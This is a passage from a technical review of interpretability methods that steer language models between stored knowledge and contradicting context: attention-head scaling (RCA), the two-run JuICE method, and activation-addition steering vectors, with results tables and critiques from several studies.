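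Multiplying a value vector by 1.2 has the same effect on the head's output as multiplying its attention weight by 1.2 after the softmax. So although Zhao and colleagues stress that RCA leaves the attention weights unchanged, it is a milder form of the edit that Ortu and colleagues used. RCA applies that edit to many heads and tokens, with a multiplier that is set automatically.

RCA was compared with ordinary decoding on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. AlignScore, like FactKB, measures whether a summary agrees with its source.

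| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, exact match | 60.6 → 64.5 | 76.1 → 77.5 |
| MemoTrap, accuracy over all items | 64.4 → 65.8 | 66.5 → 77.4 |
| News summaries, FactKB | 47.6 → 50.1 | 61.3 → 61.7 |
| News summaries, AlignScore | 58.2 → 59.5 | 65.1 → 65.9 |
| News summaries, ROUGE-L | 19.9 → 20.0 | 22.4 → 22.2 |

Most of the gains are small. The exception is the 70B model's accuracy on MemoTrap, which rose by nearly 11 points. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why the 8B model gained so little on the same test. The larger model's slight fall in ROUGE-L also conflicts with the claim that RCA improves faithfulness without losing content. They did not compare RCA with context-aware decoding, and they describe the added computation as negligible but give no timings.

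The strength γ needs careful tuning. On NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B did best at 0.04, but its score fell to 58.4% at 0.10, below the unmodified model, and to 52.1% at 0.12. The NQ-Swap results in the table are the best of six settings tried on that same test, so some of the gain could come from picking the best setting.

The formula may explain part of this sensitivity. Softmax depends only on the differences between match scores, so a head with scores of 5 and 3 distributes attention exactly like a head with scores of 2 and 0. But with γ at 0.04, RCA's gains are 1.20 and 1.12 for the first head and 1.09 and 1.03 for the second. RCA therefore amplifies some heads more than others for reasons unrelated to how well the tokens match.

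A token that matches well also doesn't necessarily support the contextual answer. Jin and colleagues found that attention to the country's name in a false statement strengthens the parametric answer, and RCA also amplifies that signal. In heads like those Ortu and colleagues found, more attention to the false word makes the model less likely to output it. RCA's effect on a given prompt is the sum of these changes, and the modest average gains on NQ-Swap suggest that they partly cancel out.

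Zhao and colleagues also checked for side effects on questions with no context or only irrelevant context. Exact match on TriviaQA went from 56.58% to 56.52%, and TruthfulQA's MC1 score did not change. These results show that RCA does little when there is no useful document to amplify. These benchmarks do not cover tasks such as following long instructions or reasoning over a correct document, where the prompt contains a lot of relevant text and RCA would be fully active.

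## When head edits cancel or reverse, and how to repair them

An edit to an attention head is useful only if the head plays the same role on new prompts as on the prompts used to select it, and often it doesn't. A head's weights are fixed, but its output depends on the prompt and on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. The same head can therefore act as a context head on one prompt and a memory head on another, and editing one head can change what later heads do.

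The context head from the attention-scaling example raises the logit gap (Rome's logit minus Paris's) by 3 per unit of attention to "Rome" and lowers it by 0.6 per unit of attention to "France". With its attention split equally, the head raised the gap, favoring Rome. On a prompt where 10% of its attention goes to "Rome" and 90% to "France", it lowers the gap by 0.24, favoring Paris. The effect reverses when attention to "Rome" falls below one sixth, with the rest on "France".

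### Heads that change sides

Li and colleagues found such reversals in Gemma-2b, using only countries whose capital the model gave correctly. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the average change in the probability of each answer. The table lists the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the contextual answer in substitution conflicts. Head 9.3 is head 3 in layer 9.

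| Head removed | Contextual answer, substitution | Contextual answer, coherent | Parametric answer, substitution | Parametric answer, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

In substitution conflicts, all four heads act as memory heads, since removing them makes the model follow the context more. (The paper calls them "context heads" because of this same effect.) In coherent conflicts, heads 9.3 and 13.5 act as context heads, so removing them has the opposite effect. Pruning head 9.3 to make the model follow its documents would therefore work with a single false sentence, but would make the model follow a persuasive passage less.

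Removing whole blocks gave similar results. Removing almost any attention or feed-forward block lowered the parametric answer's probability on plain questions and raised it in coherent conflicts. Only 6 of the 26 attention blocks and one feed-forward block raised it in all three conditions. Part of this pattern comes from the starting values. The parametric answer starts with a high probability on plain questions, so a disturbance will mostly lower it, and it starts near 0.03 in coherent conflicts, where it can hardly fall. Measuring the logit gap would avoid much of this effect. The reversal of head 9.3 is harder to explain by starting values, because removing heads 8.0 and 15.6 raised the contextual probability in the same passages, so that probability had room to move in both directions.

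### What the replications found

Two replications of Ortu and colleagues' 2024 study also found that a head's effect depends on the prompt. The original edit multiplied a few heads' attention to the false word in the prompt, which made the model rank the true word above the false one more often.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the true word in the prompt instead of the false one and applied the same edit. GPT-2 small repeated the true word less than 90% of the time when attention was multiplied by 5, and less than 70% when it was multiplied by 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong outputs were mostly "the" or "also". These heads evidently suppress copying in general, so strengthening them helps when the word in the prompt is false but causes errors when it is true.

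Suppressing a copied word does not supply another answer. In 62% of GPT-2 small's prompts, the subject already contained the true answer. With a multiplier of 10, the model gave the true word on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the rest, where 45% of its outputs were neither the true word nor the false one. In Pythia-6.9B, the edit raised true answers from about 30% to about 40% on prompts whose subject did not contain the answer. Editing random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small had little effect at multipliers up to 10, which supports the claim that the chosen heads matter.

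The direction of some heads' effects in Pythia-6.9B depended on the type of answer. Head 24.5 supported the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect on the logit gap was only 0.03 over the whole dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Ranking heads by average effect would miss this head, although it strongly affects individual prompts.

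The original edit's success also depended on the subject of the prompt. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, sorted GPT-2 small's prompts by subject and found that more than half were about cars or computers. Most of these prompts asked which company made a product, and many product names begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator". After the edit, the true word won more often than the false one for cars, computers and telecommunications, but the false word still won more often for every other subject.

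They also found a fault in the data. Ortu and colleagues describe their prompts as ones the model completes correctly without the false statement, but this was true of only 5,179 of GPT-2 small's 10,000 prompts. The main result still held on a refiltered set of 6,098 prompts, where the edit raised the true word's share of wins from 5% to 46%.

On Llama 3.1 8B the effect was much weaker. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false word, while support for the true word was spread over many heads. They switched off the first head and, separately, multiplied the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true word by 5. Both edits had only a mild effect, raising the share of true answers from 15% to 22%. The model may have no small group of heads that determines the outcome, or the attribution method may have failed to find it.

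### Why useful edits cancel

Edits that help individually can also interfere with each other. Li and colleagues studied coherent conflicts by ranking Gemma-2b's heads on a small part of the World Capital data, according to how much pruning each one raised the probability of the true capital. They then pruned the top heads together and tested the pruned model on the rest of the data.

| Heads pruned | Probability of the true capital |
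|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Each of the seven extra heads helped on its own, but adding them removed nearly half of the gain. A likely cause is that pruning changes the residual stream, and later heads respond to the change.

Suppose two early heads, A and B, each add 1 to the gap by copying Rome, a later head C adds 0.5, and everything else adds −1. The total is 1.5, so Rome ranks first. Head C also copies Rome, but it does so more strongly when the residual stream contains less evidence of Rome already. (All these numbers are invented.)

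| Edit | A | B | C | Everything else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Prune A | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Prune B | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Prune both | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1.0 |

Pruning either head lowers the gap by 0.8. If the effects added up, pruning both would bring the gap to −0.1 and Paris would score higher. Instead, C makes up for the missing heads and the gap ends up higher than after pruning only one, which testing heads one at a time would not have revealed.

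### Running the model twice

JuICE (Just Run Twice), the method that Li and colleagues propose, requires each head to help in every type of conflict and bases the edit on outputs from an unedited run. To make a model favour its memory, it works as follows:

1. Take four facts with known answers. Write each as a plain question, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict.
2. For each head, try several positive and several negative scaling factors. Record how much each changes the probability of the desired answer in each type of prompt.
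3. Discard any head whose total score is negative for any type of prompt. From the rest, keep the K heads that help most when scaled up and the K that help most when scaled down. K is 5 for the smaller models and 10 for the larger ones.
4. For a new prompt, run the unedited model once and save the outputs of the selected heads.
5. Run the model again and add a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head's new output.

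In the second run, the head's output becomes

$$o_h^{\text{new}} = o_h^{(2)} + \beta\, o_h^{(1)}$$

where $o_h^{(1)}$ is the saved output, $o_h^{(2)}$ is what the head computes in the second run, and β is positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken. If the head's output is the same in both runs, this is ordinary scaling with a head scale of 1 + β, and β = −1 amounts to pruning. The difference appears when an earlier edit has changed the head's input.

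Suppose, with new invented numbers, that an early head A adds 1 to the gap, a later head B adds 2, and everything else adds −1.5, so the total is again 1.5. Head B needs A's signal to locate "Rome" in the prompt. Without that signal, B attends to "France" and adds −1.5 instead of 2.

| Edit | A | B | Everything else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prune A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
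| Prune B | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Prune both | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| JuICE, β = −1 | 0 | −3.5 | −1.5 | −5.0 |

Both heads look like context heads when tested alone. But once A is removed, B supports Paris, and pruning B too loses that support. JuICE instead keeps B's new contribution of −1.5 and subtracts its original contribution of 2.

The second run helps here because B changes in the desired direction. It would not help in the earlier example with head C, where editing A and B with β = −1 would leave C adding 2, just as pruning them does. If JuICE also edited C, it would subtract only C's original 0.5 and leave 1.5, so Rome would still score higher than Paris, whereas pruning all three heads would put Paris ahead. A more negative β could overcome this, which is one reason to tune it. In Gemma-2b, the two-run version gave steady gains as Li and colleagues edited more heads, while the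 single-run version was unstable.

Besides the four examples, a user needs a separate validation set for choosing β. Li and colleagues choose it from 0 to 5 for strengthening and from 0 to −3 for weakening. Choosing the heads takes little data. On Gemma-2b, results were similar with one to ten examples.

### What the two-layer model proves

To explain why one head could support both answers, Li and colleagues analyse a transformer with two layers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward block. It has two tasks, and the prompts for both end with the same query token. In factual recall, the prompt contains a subject among irrelevant tokens, and the model must output the fact it has stored about that subject. In induction, the query token also occurs earlier in the prompt, and the model must copy the token that followed it. A conflict prompt contains both a subject and an earlier copy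 of the query token, so the two tasks give different answers.

The first head passes information about each token to the next position, which allows the second head to recognise the token after the earlier query. The second head also attends to the subject. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly it attends to the token to copy and to the subject, and let $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it turns each into an answer. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the logits are approximately

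$$z_{\text{copy}} = \frac{C_3 e^{C_1}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2}, \qquad z_{\text{fact}} = \frac{C_4 e^{C_2}}{e^{C_1}+e^{C_2}+T-2}$$

The model recalls the fact if $C_4 e^{C_2}$ is greater than $C_3 e^{C_1}$, and copies otherwise.

The first proposition states that a model of this kind can solve both tasks perfectly. The second states that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can produce the second head, assuming that the first head is already perfect, attention has no softmax, and the vectors for different tokens are exactly orthogonal. Together, they show that one head can serve both memory and context and that ordinary training can produce such a head, but they don't show that Gemma's heads arose this way. The toy model also has no equivalent of a long persuasive passage, so it can't explain why head 9.3 reverses between the two types of conflict.

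A third proposition compares JuICE with pruning when copying dominates. The numbers below follow from the paper's formulas with $C_1 = 4$, $C_2 = 2$, $C_3 = C_4 = 1$ and $T = 10$.

| Edit | Logit of the copied token | Logit of the stored fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Prune both heads | 0 | 0 |
| JuICE, β = −1 | −0.72 | 0.35 |
| Prune the first head only | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The proposition proves that pruning both heads leaves the model guessing at random, while JuICE recovers the fact. But the last row, which the proposition does not cover, shows that pruning only the first head also recovers the fact. So the proposition shows that JuICE beats one poor choice of heads to prune, but not whether it beats a good one. In a real model, pruning two heads would not reduce the output to a guess, because hundreds of other heads and all the feed-forward blocks would remain.

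### Results when memory is right

Li and colleagues tested six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company headquarters, and chose the heads using only the capitals. The table gives the average percentage of true answers on plain questions, substitution conflicts and coherent conflicts, in that order. PH3 is the pruning method based on path patching. The single-run version of JuICE selects heads in the same way as the full version but scales their current outputs instead of adding saved ones.

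| Method | Gemma-2b | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1 / 11.3 / 0.2 | 78.7 / 11.0 / 0.4 |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1 / 29.6 / 10.5 | 78.7 / 70.1 / 3.7 |
| PH3, heads chosen on 200 examples | 61.2 / 41.1 / 42.4 | 80.7 / 78.1 / 39.2 |
| PH3, heads chosen on 4 examples | 63.5 / 25.7 / 0.1 | 77.3 / 77.1 / 41.9 |
| JuICE, single run | 76.7 / 59.4 / 52.7 | 80.2 / 77.4 / 73.7 |
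| JuICE | 79.1 / 75.3 / 73.4 | 84.5 / 84.2 / 84.7 |

On Gemma-2b, JuICE nearly removes the effect of the false text. PH3 also improves answers when the text conflicts with the model's knowledge, but it lowers accuracy on plain questions by 17 points, and on questions about book authors from 73.0% to 33.3%. JuICE probably avoids such losses because it selects only heads that also help on plain questions.

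In the substitution column for Llama 3 8B, a plain instruction, both versions of PH3 and single-run JuICE all score between 70% and 78%. On coherent passages, the same four methods range from 3.7% to 73.7%. Tests on one-sentence conflicts alone would have given little reason to prefer one head edit over another.

Choosing and scaling the heads accounts for more of JuICE's gain than running the model twice. In coherent conflicts on Gemma-2b, the single-run version adds 52.5 points and the second run adds another 20.7. Across the six models, the second run adds between 3 points (OLMo 7B) and 21 points (Gemma-2b). On OLMo's substitution conflicts, PH3 scores slightly higher than JuICE (78.4% against 77.5%).

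JuICE also fails in some cases that the averages don't show. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, named the right company headquarters on 36.2% of plain questions but on only 2.1% of coherent conflicts with JuICE, although it reached 94.1% on capitals with the same heads edited. Rewording the prompts lowered Gemma-2b's average on substitution conflicts to 64.5%. All six models tested are base models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger or instruction-tuned models.

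JuICE's results may also help explain the weak replication on Llama 3.1 8B. The replication study ranked heads by attribution and edited one or two. Li and colleagues used the closely related Llama 3 8B, chose heads by measuring the effect of scaling them, and edited up to 20. Their success suggests that attribution can miss heads that matter, though the prompts also differed.

### Results when the context is right

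To favour the context, Li and colleagues chose heads on the proverb endings in MemoTrap and tested them on NQ-Swap and all four parts of MemoTrap. These are the exact-match percentages for Gemma-2b, with context-aware decoding at α = 1:

| Test | Unmodified | Context-aware decoding | PH3, 200 examples | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 38.7 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Hateful statements | 70.7 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
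| History of science | 29.9 | 16.9 | 46.5 | 47.0 |
| Proverb endings | 26.5 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 74.6 |
| Proverb translations | 59.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Average | 45.0 | 51.1 | 60.0 | 66.2 |

Context-aware decoding cut the score on the history of science from 29.9% to 16.9%, even though following the prompt was correct. It also lowered this score on Phi-2 and StableLM 2, but raised it on Llama 2 7B from 13.3% to 20.2%. The paper doesn't explain the fall, which may have happened because the contrast changed the wording or length of the answers, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

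JuICE's largest gain is on proverb endings, the task used to choose its heads. Without that task, its average lead over PH3 on Gemma-2b shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.5. NQ-Swap, the only test with a real document, gives a less favourable picture of the method across models:

| Model | Unmodified | Context-aware decoding | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 38.7 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 29.8 | 49.5 |
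| Llama 3 8B | 18.5 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 17.1 | 41.0 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 | 24.8 | 41.1 | 30.1 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 10.4 | 37.0 | 13.0 |

JuICE clearly beats context-aware decoding on one model, comes close to it on two, and trails it by 11 to 24 points on the other three. These figures give little reason to prefer JuICE, which needs access to individual heads, for a system that reads retrieved documents. Choosing the heads on document questions instead of proverbs might change this, but the paper reports no such test. All four OLMo results for context-aware decoding on MemoTrap are identical to those for a plain instruction, which suggests a copying error, so these results need caution too.

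### Conflicts within memory

Two answers can also compete when the prompt contains no document, because the training data contradicted itself. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested head edits on such conflicts, where the model learned both answers in training. They further trained four language models on invented biographies. For 1,000 people, two biographies disagreed about one detail, such as the university the person attended, and another 1,000 people had only one biography each. The researchers built a second set from DynamicQA, a collection of real facts that includes changing and disputed ones, by adding contradictory versions of some contexts.

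For each prompt, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer. They then tried to switch the model from one answer to the other, either by pruning the heads behind the unwanted answer or by using JuICE to amplify the heads behind the wanted one, with a factor of 5. They repeated both edits after leaving out every head that contributed strongly to both answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched with and without these shared heads.

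| Model | Invented facts, pruning | Invented facts, JuICE | Real facts, pruning | Real facts, JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6 → 66.9 | 96.0 → 98.3 | 43.4 → 41.0 | 77.7 → 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 → 84.0 | 91.5 → 98.8 | 46.2 → 40.9 | 57.3 → 73.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6 → 99.4 | 99.4 → 99.8 | 51.6 → 51.1 | 68.4 → 87.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 → 81.7 | 83.9 → 97.0 | 33.1 → 20.3 | 48.3 → 55.5 |

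With invented facts, dropping the shared heads roughly doubled the success of pruning on three models, which fits the evidence that pruning works poorly on heads that support both answers. With real facts, dropping them made pruning less successful, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially. Real facts also left fewer specialised heads, an average of 5 to 11 per prompt compared with 7 to 14 for invented facts. JuICE did at least as well without the shared heads as with them in every case, but it still switched fewer answers on real facts than on invented ones.

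These success rates overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Pham and colleagues chose the heads separately for each prompt and needed to know both competing answers to do so. They also tested a fixed list of heads that ranked among the top contributors on at least half of the prompts. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a model trained without the contradictions switched 3% to 29% of answers on real facts. They did not try JuICE with the fixed list. They also did not amplify heads in a single run, so the results don't show how much JuICE's second run contributed.

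The experiments help locate the competition. In GPT-2 XL, the certainty of early-exit readings rose steadily through the middle layers whether or not the training data contained a contradiction. From layer 40 of 48, certainty kept rising in the model trained without contradictions and fell in the other. The other three models also showed a divergence between the two training conditions in late layers. A user looking for heads to edit could therefore start with the last layers, although other heads may matter on other prompts.

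### Matching the edit to the conflict

Scaling attention is easier in models that read both images and text than in models that read retrieved documents, because the image's positions in the input are always known. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used images that contradict common knowledge, such as a wolf howling at the sun. Given only the text "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT-7B assigned "moon" a probability of 78%. With the image, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%.

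The method edits 20 attention heads that favour the image and 20 that favour stored knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image heads placed about 60% of the last token's attention on the image, compared with 22% for the average head. To favour stored knowledge, the method reduces the image heads' attention to the image and increases the knowledge heads' attention to the text. The paper reports that such edits can steer the model towards either source. But the method applies the same strength to every prompt, and an edit that helps when the sources conflict can do harm when they agree.

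In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) adjust the strength of the edit to the size of the conflict between the image and the text in the prompt. The Qwen3 model they tested answered correctly 85.4% of the time from the image alone and 94.5% with text that agreed with the image, but only 47.3% with text that contradicted it. Discarding the text would prevent those errors but would also lose the benefit of text that agrees.

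To find the heads, they run the model on the image alone, on the text alone and on both together. They replace one head's output in the combined run with its output from each single-source run, and measure how much the gap between the two answers changes. A head scores highly only if its image-only output moves the answer towards the image and its text-only output moves it towards the text. Like JuICE's filter, this rule excludes heads with inconsistent effects, but it tests them on only one type of conflict.

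The edit adds an offset to the selected heads' attention scores before the softmax:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij} \pm \eta\, c_h$$

The sign is plus for tokens from the source the user trusts and minus for tokens from the other source. The strength of the edit is η, and $c_h$ is the head's score as a fraction of the highest score. With $\eta c_h = 0.5$, a trusted token's attention relative to an untrusted one increases by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Because the change comes before the softmax, the attention weights still sum to 1, unlike in the edit from Ortu and colleagues' 2024 study.

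A detector sets η for each prompt. It compares the model's image-only and text-only logits for the tokens that appear in either top 50, and calculates their cosine similarity $r$, which is 1 when the two sets of logits are proportional. The strength is then

$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{1 + e^{(r - r_0)/w}}$$

where $r_0$ is a threshold chosen on 200 examples and $w$ controls how gradual the change is. Suppose $r_0$ is 0.8 and $w$ is 0.05. A prompt with a similarity of 0.7 gets 88% of the maximum strength, and one with a similarity of 0.9 gets 12%. The detector therefore weakens the edit when the sources agree but never switches it off completely. A user who wants no change on such prompts would have to add a cut-off.

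The detector measures disagreement, but the user still decides which source to trust. Its threshold may also need recalibrating for other data. Pan and colleagues made their agreeing examples by rewriting the contradictory texts to include the image's answer, so the agreeing and contradictory examples are probably easier to separate than ordinary prompts. Real captions can be vague, irrelevant or only partly wrong, and low similarity may then mean that one source contains little information about the question.

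## Adding a steering vector to shift the balance

Head edits depend on choosing the right heads, and a head that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. A steering vector avoids that choice by acting on the residual stream, where the outputs of all heads and feed-forward blocks add up. The user multiplies a vector $v$ by a steering coefficient $c$ and adds the result to the stream at one layer, and every later layer works from the changed values.

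If the later layers passed the vector on unchanged, the gap between Paris and Rome (Paris's logit minus Rome's) would become

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} \approx \text{gap} + c\,(u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}})\cdot v$$

where $u$ is a token's output vector. Suppose the gap is −1 and the dot product is 0.4. A coefficient of 3 then raises the gap to 0.2, so Paris wins, and a coefficient of −3 lowers it to −2.2. The same vector can therefore favour either answer, depending on the sign of $c$. As with head edits, the formula leaves out how later layers respond.

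### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced a way to make such a vector from two short prompts, with no training. Activation addition works as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer.
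3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position.
4. Run the user's prompt, add $c$ times the difference at the same layer, starting at the first token, and let the model continue.

For position $i$, with $h^+$ and $h^-$ as the two recordings, the edit is

$$x_i' = x_i + c\,(h^+_i - h^-_i)$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts have in common, so they should be alike except for the property being steered. The opposite prompt can be a negation ("I do not talk about weddings constantly") or a blank space. Turner and colleagues tried several pairs before finding ones that worked, and each of their example texts is the most striking of three attempts, so the examples show what effects a vector can have but don't establish how often it produces them.

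The layer and the coefficient were chosen by trial, while the starting position stayed fixed at the first token. The coefficients tested were usually between 3 and 20. In GPT-2 XL, a wedding vector worked best at layer 6, where it raised the share of outputs containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. It became less effective in later layers.

A 2024 revision of the paper added tests on newer models. On 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3 8B. Steering also raised the share of negative film reviews that Llama 3 continued in a positive tone from 41.7% to 66.9%, but it made the text less fluent. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They concern tone, where many outputs count as a success, whereas a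 knowledge conflict has one desired answer.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether steering damages unrelated knowledge. They had the model complete 29,774 factual sentences with and without the wedding vector, and the right word appeared among its top predictions about equally often. They did not test reasoning. A vector for knowledge conflicts could easily do more harm on the same test, because it is meant to change which fact the model outputs.

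### From one pair to an average

The two prompts in a single pair also differ in ways unrelated to the intended property. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, one for reliance on memory rather than context and one for the topic. Three pairs of prompts about different countries might give the differences (1.2, 0.9), (0.8, −1.1) and (1.0, 0.2). Adding the first difference alone would shift the topic by 0.9 as well as increasing reliance on memory by 1.2. The average of the three is (1.0, 0), so adding it would increase reliance on memory without changing the topic.

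Most later work therefore uses a mean-difference vector, which averages over $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen pairs varied widely from one sample to the next. With 200 to 500 pairs, vectors from different samples were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

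Some properties have no obvious opposite to subtract. Averaging activations over only the examples that show the property doesn't work well by itself, because a model's activations share a large common offset. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) proposes subtracting this offset, which improved results for GPT-J at the best layer but not at every layer. This step is rarely necessary for knowledge conflicts, because the same question with and without a false passage already provides a contrasting pair.

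### One direction for several kinds of conflict

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested whether a single vector can control the choice between memory and context across different conflicts. Their October 2026 study builds it in five steps:

1. Write each question as a clean prompt ("What is the capital of France?") and as a conflict prompt that puts a false passage before the same question. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly on their own and in four paraphrases, but answers wrongly after the passage.
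2. At every layer, average the residual stream at the last prompt token, separately for clean and conflict prompts.
3. Choose the layer where the two averages have the lowest cosine similarity, leaving out the final layer.
4. Subtract the conflict average from the clean average to get $v$.
5. On a new conflict prompt, add $c\,v$ at that layer, at the last prompt token only.

A positive $c$ favours the parametric answer, and a negative $c$ favours the contextual one. The rule selected layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and layer 21 in Qwen3 8B. When Lou and colleagues steered at each layer in turn, the effect tended to peak near the selected layer.

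They split NQ-Swap into 70% for building the vector, 15% for choosing the coefficient and 15% for the final test. They searched up to the first 256 tokens of each output for the two answers and labeled the output parametric only, contextual only, both, or neither. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contain only the wanted answer, without and with steering. MacNoise is another set of questions with altered passages.

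| Model | NQ-Swap, towards memory | NQ-Swap, towards context | MacNoise, towards memory | MacNoise, towards context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 | 46.1 → 57.5 | 27.3 → 32.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 | 50.8 → 54.5 | 22.2 → 35.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 | 45.5 → 76.9 | 25.4 → 40.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 | 50.3 → 61.6 | 23.8 → 31.1 |

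Steering helped in all 16 comparisons, while control vectors from random splits of the data left the scores almost unchanged. The gains ranged from 4 to 48 points, but the lead over other methods was small. JuICE, which edits attention heads using two runs, usually scored within 5 points of steering and did better in three comparisons. The paper marks its 55.5% for Llama on NQ-Swap as the best result for steering towards the context, but two other steering methods in the same comparison reached 56.8% and 57.2%.

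The labels obscure some of the shift from following the passage to answering from memory. Asked when the first Ninja Turtles came out, Llama followed the passage and answered 1999. With a moderate coefficient it wrote that the first comic appeared "in 1984, not 1999", and with a stronger one it answered only 1984. The middle answer clearly favours memory, but it counts as "both" because it contains both dates. For other prompts, steering did not change the answer. After a passage that placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, one model kept answering "Africa" at every coefficient up to 3.

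### How far the direction carries over

Lou and colleagues then applied the NQ-Swap vector for Llama 3.1 8B to other datasets without rebuilding it. ParaConflict contains coherent conflicts, and CounterFact contains short false statements. The last two columns give accuracy on questions with no conflicting text, all of which the unsteered model answered correctly.

| Test | Towards memory | Towards context | No conflict, steered to memory | No conflict, steered to context |
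|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise | 46.2 → 60.0 | 27.0 → 34.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 |
| ParaConflict | 15.8 → 83.9 | 81.4 → 90.8 | 98.0 | 85.5 |
| CounterFact | 35.7 → 38.9 | 60.0 → 60.7 | 88.8 | 91.7 |
| MemoTrap | 66.7 → 75.4 | 30.0 → 53.3 | 84.2 | 91.1 |

The ParaConflict result is the most encouraging, because some attention heads reverse their effect between short and coherent conflicts, while this vector's effect did not reverse. The vector had almost no effect on CounterFact. It also lowered scores substantially when there was no conflict. Even steering towards memory lowered them by up to 19 points on questions that the model could already answer from memory, perhaps because the vector pushed the residual stream beyond its usual range.

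Some of the gains may come from excluding invalid outputs. For MacNoise steered towards memory, an appendix shows the number of valid outputs falling from 1,047 without steering to 749 at the selected coefficient of 1.6, and to 159 at 2.0. The appendix reports 72.4% parametric answers at the selected coefficient, against 46.7% without steering. If the 72.4% covers only valid outputs, about 52% of all 1,047 prompts got parametric answers, and most of the gain disappears. The main results should include every output, but they report 60.0% for what appears to be the same setting, so the true gain is unclear.

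It is also unclear how far the vector represents a choice between sources. Only the conflict prompts contain a passage, so the vector could partly encode whether a passage is present. To test this, Lou and colleagues built two other vectors, one from passages that agreed with the model and one from passages unrelated to the question. All three vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. On ParaConflict, the irrelevant-passage vector raised parametric answers from 15.9% to 74.0%, and the conflict vector raised them to 86.5%. When steering towards the context, the irrelevant-passage vector gained only 1.5 points, while the conflict vector gained nearly 15. The conflict therefore contributes something, mostly when steering towards the context, but much of the effect towards memory comes from making the model behave as if it had read no passage.

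Small changes to the procedure also had large and inconsistent effects. Adding the vector between the attention and feed-forward blocks, instead of after both, cut Gemma's parametric score on NQ-Swap from 80.9% to 33.8%, about what it scored without steering. The same change raised Mistral's contextual score from 60.2% to 71.1%. Anyone applying the method to a new model should test both positions.

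Lou and colleagues also tried the vector on tasks without a planted rival answer. Scores rose most, by 5 to 20 points, on RGB, a set of 100 questions with deliberately false documents, where answers counted as correct if they followed the document. On CRAG, which uses ordinary web passages, scores rose by only 1 to 2.5 points. The explanation that steering improves the use of documents needs confirming, because an appendix analysing corrected answers on these tasks refers to positive coefficients, which favour memory by the paper's definition.

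### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

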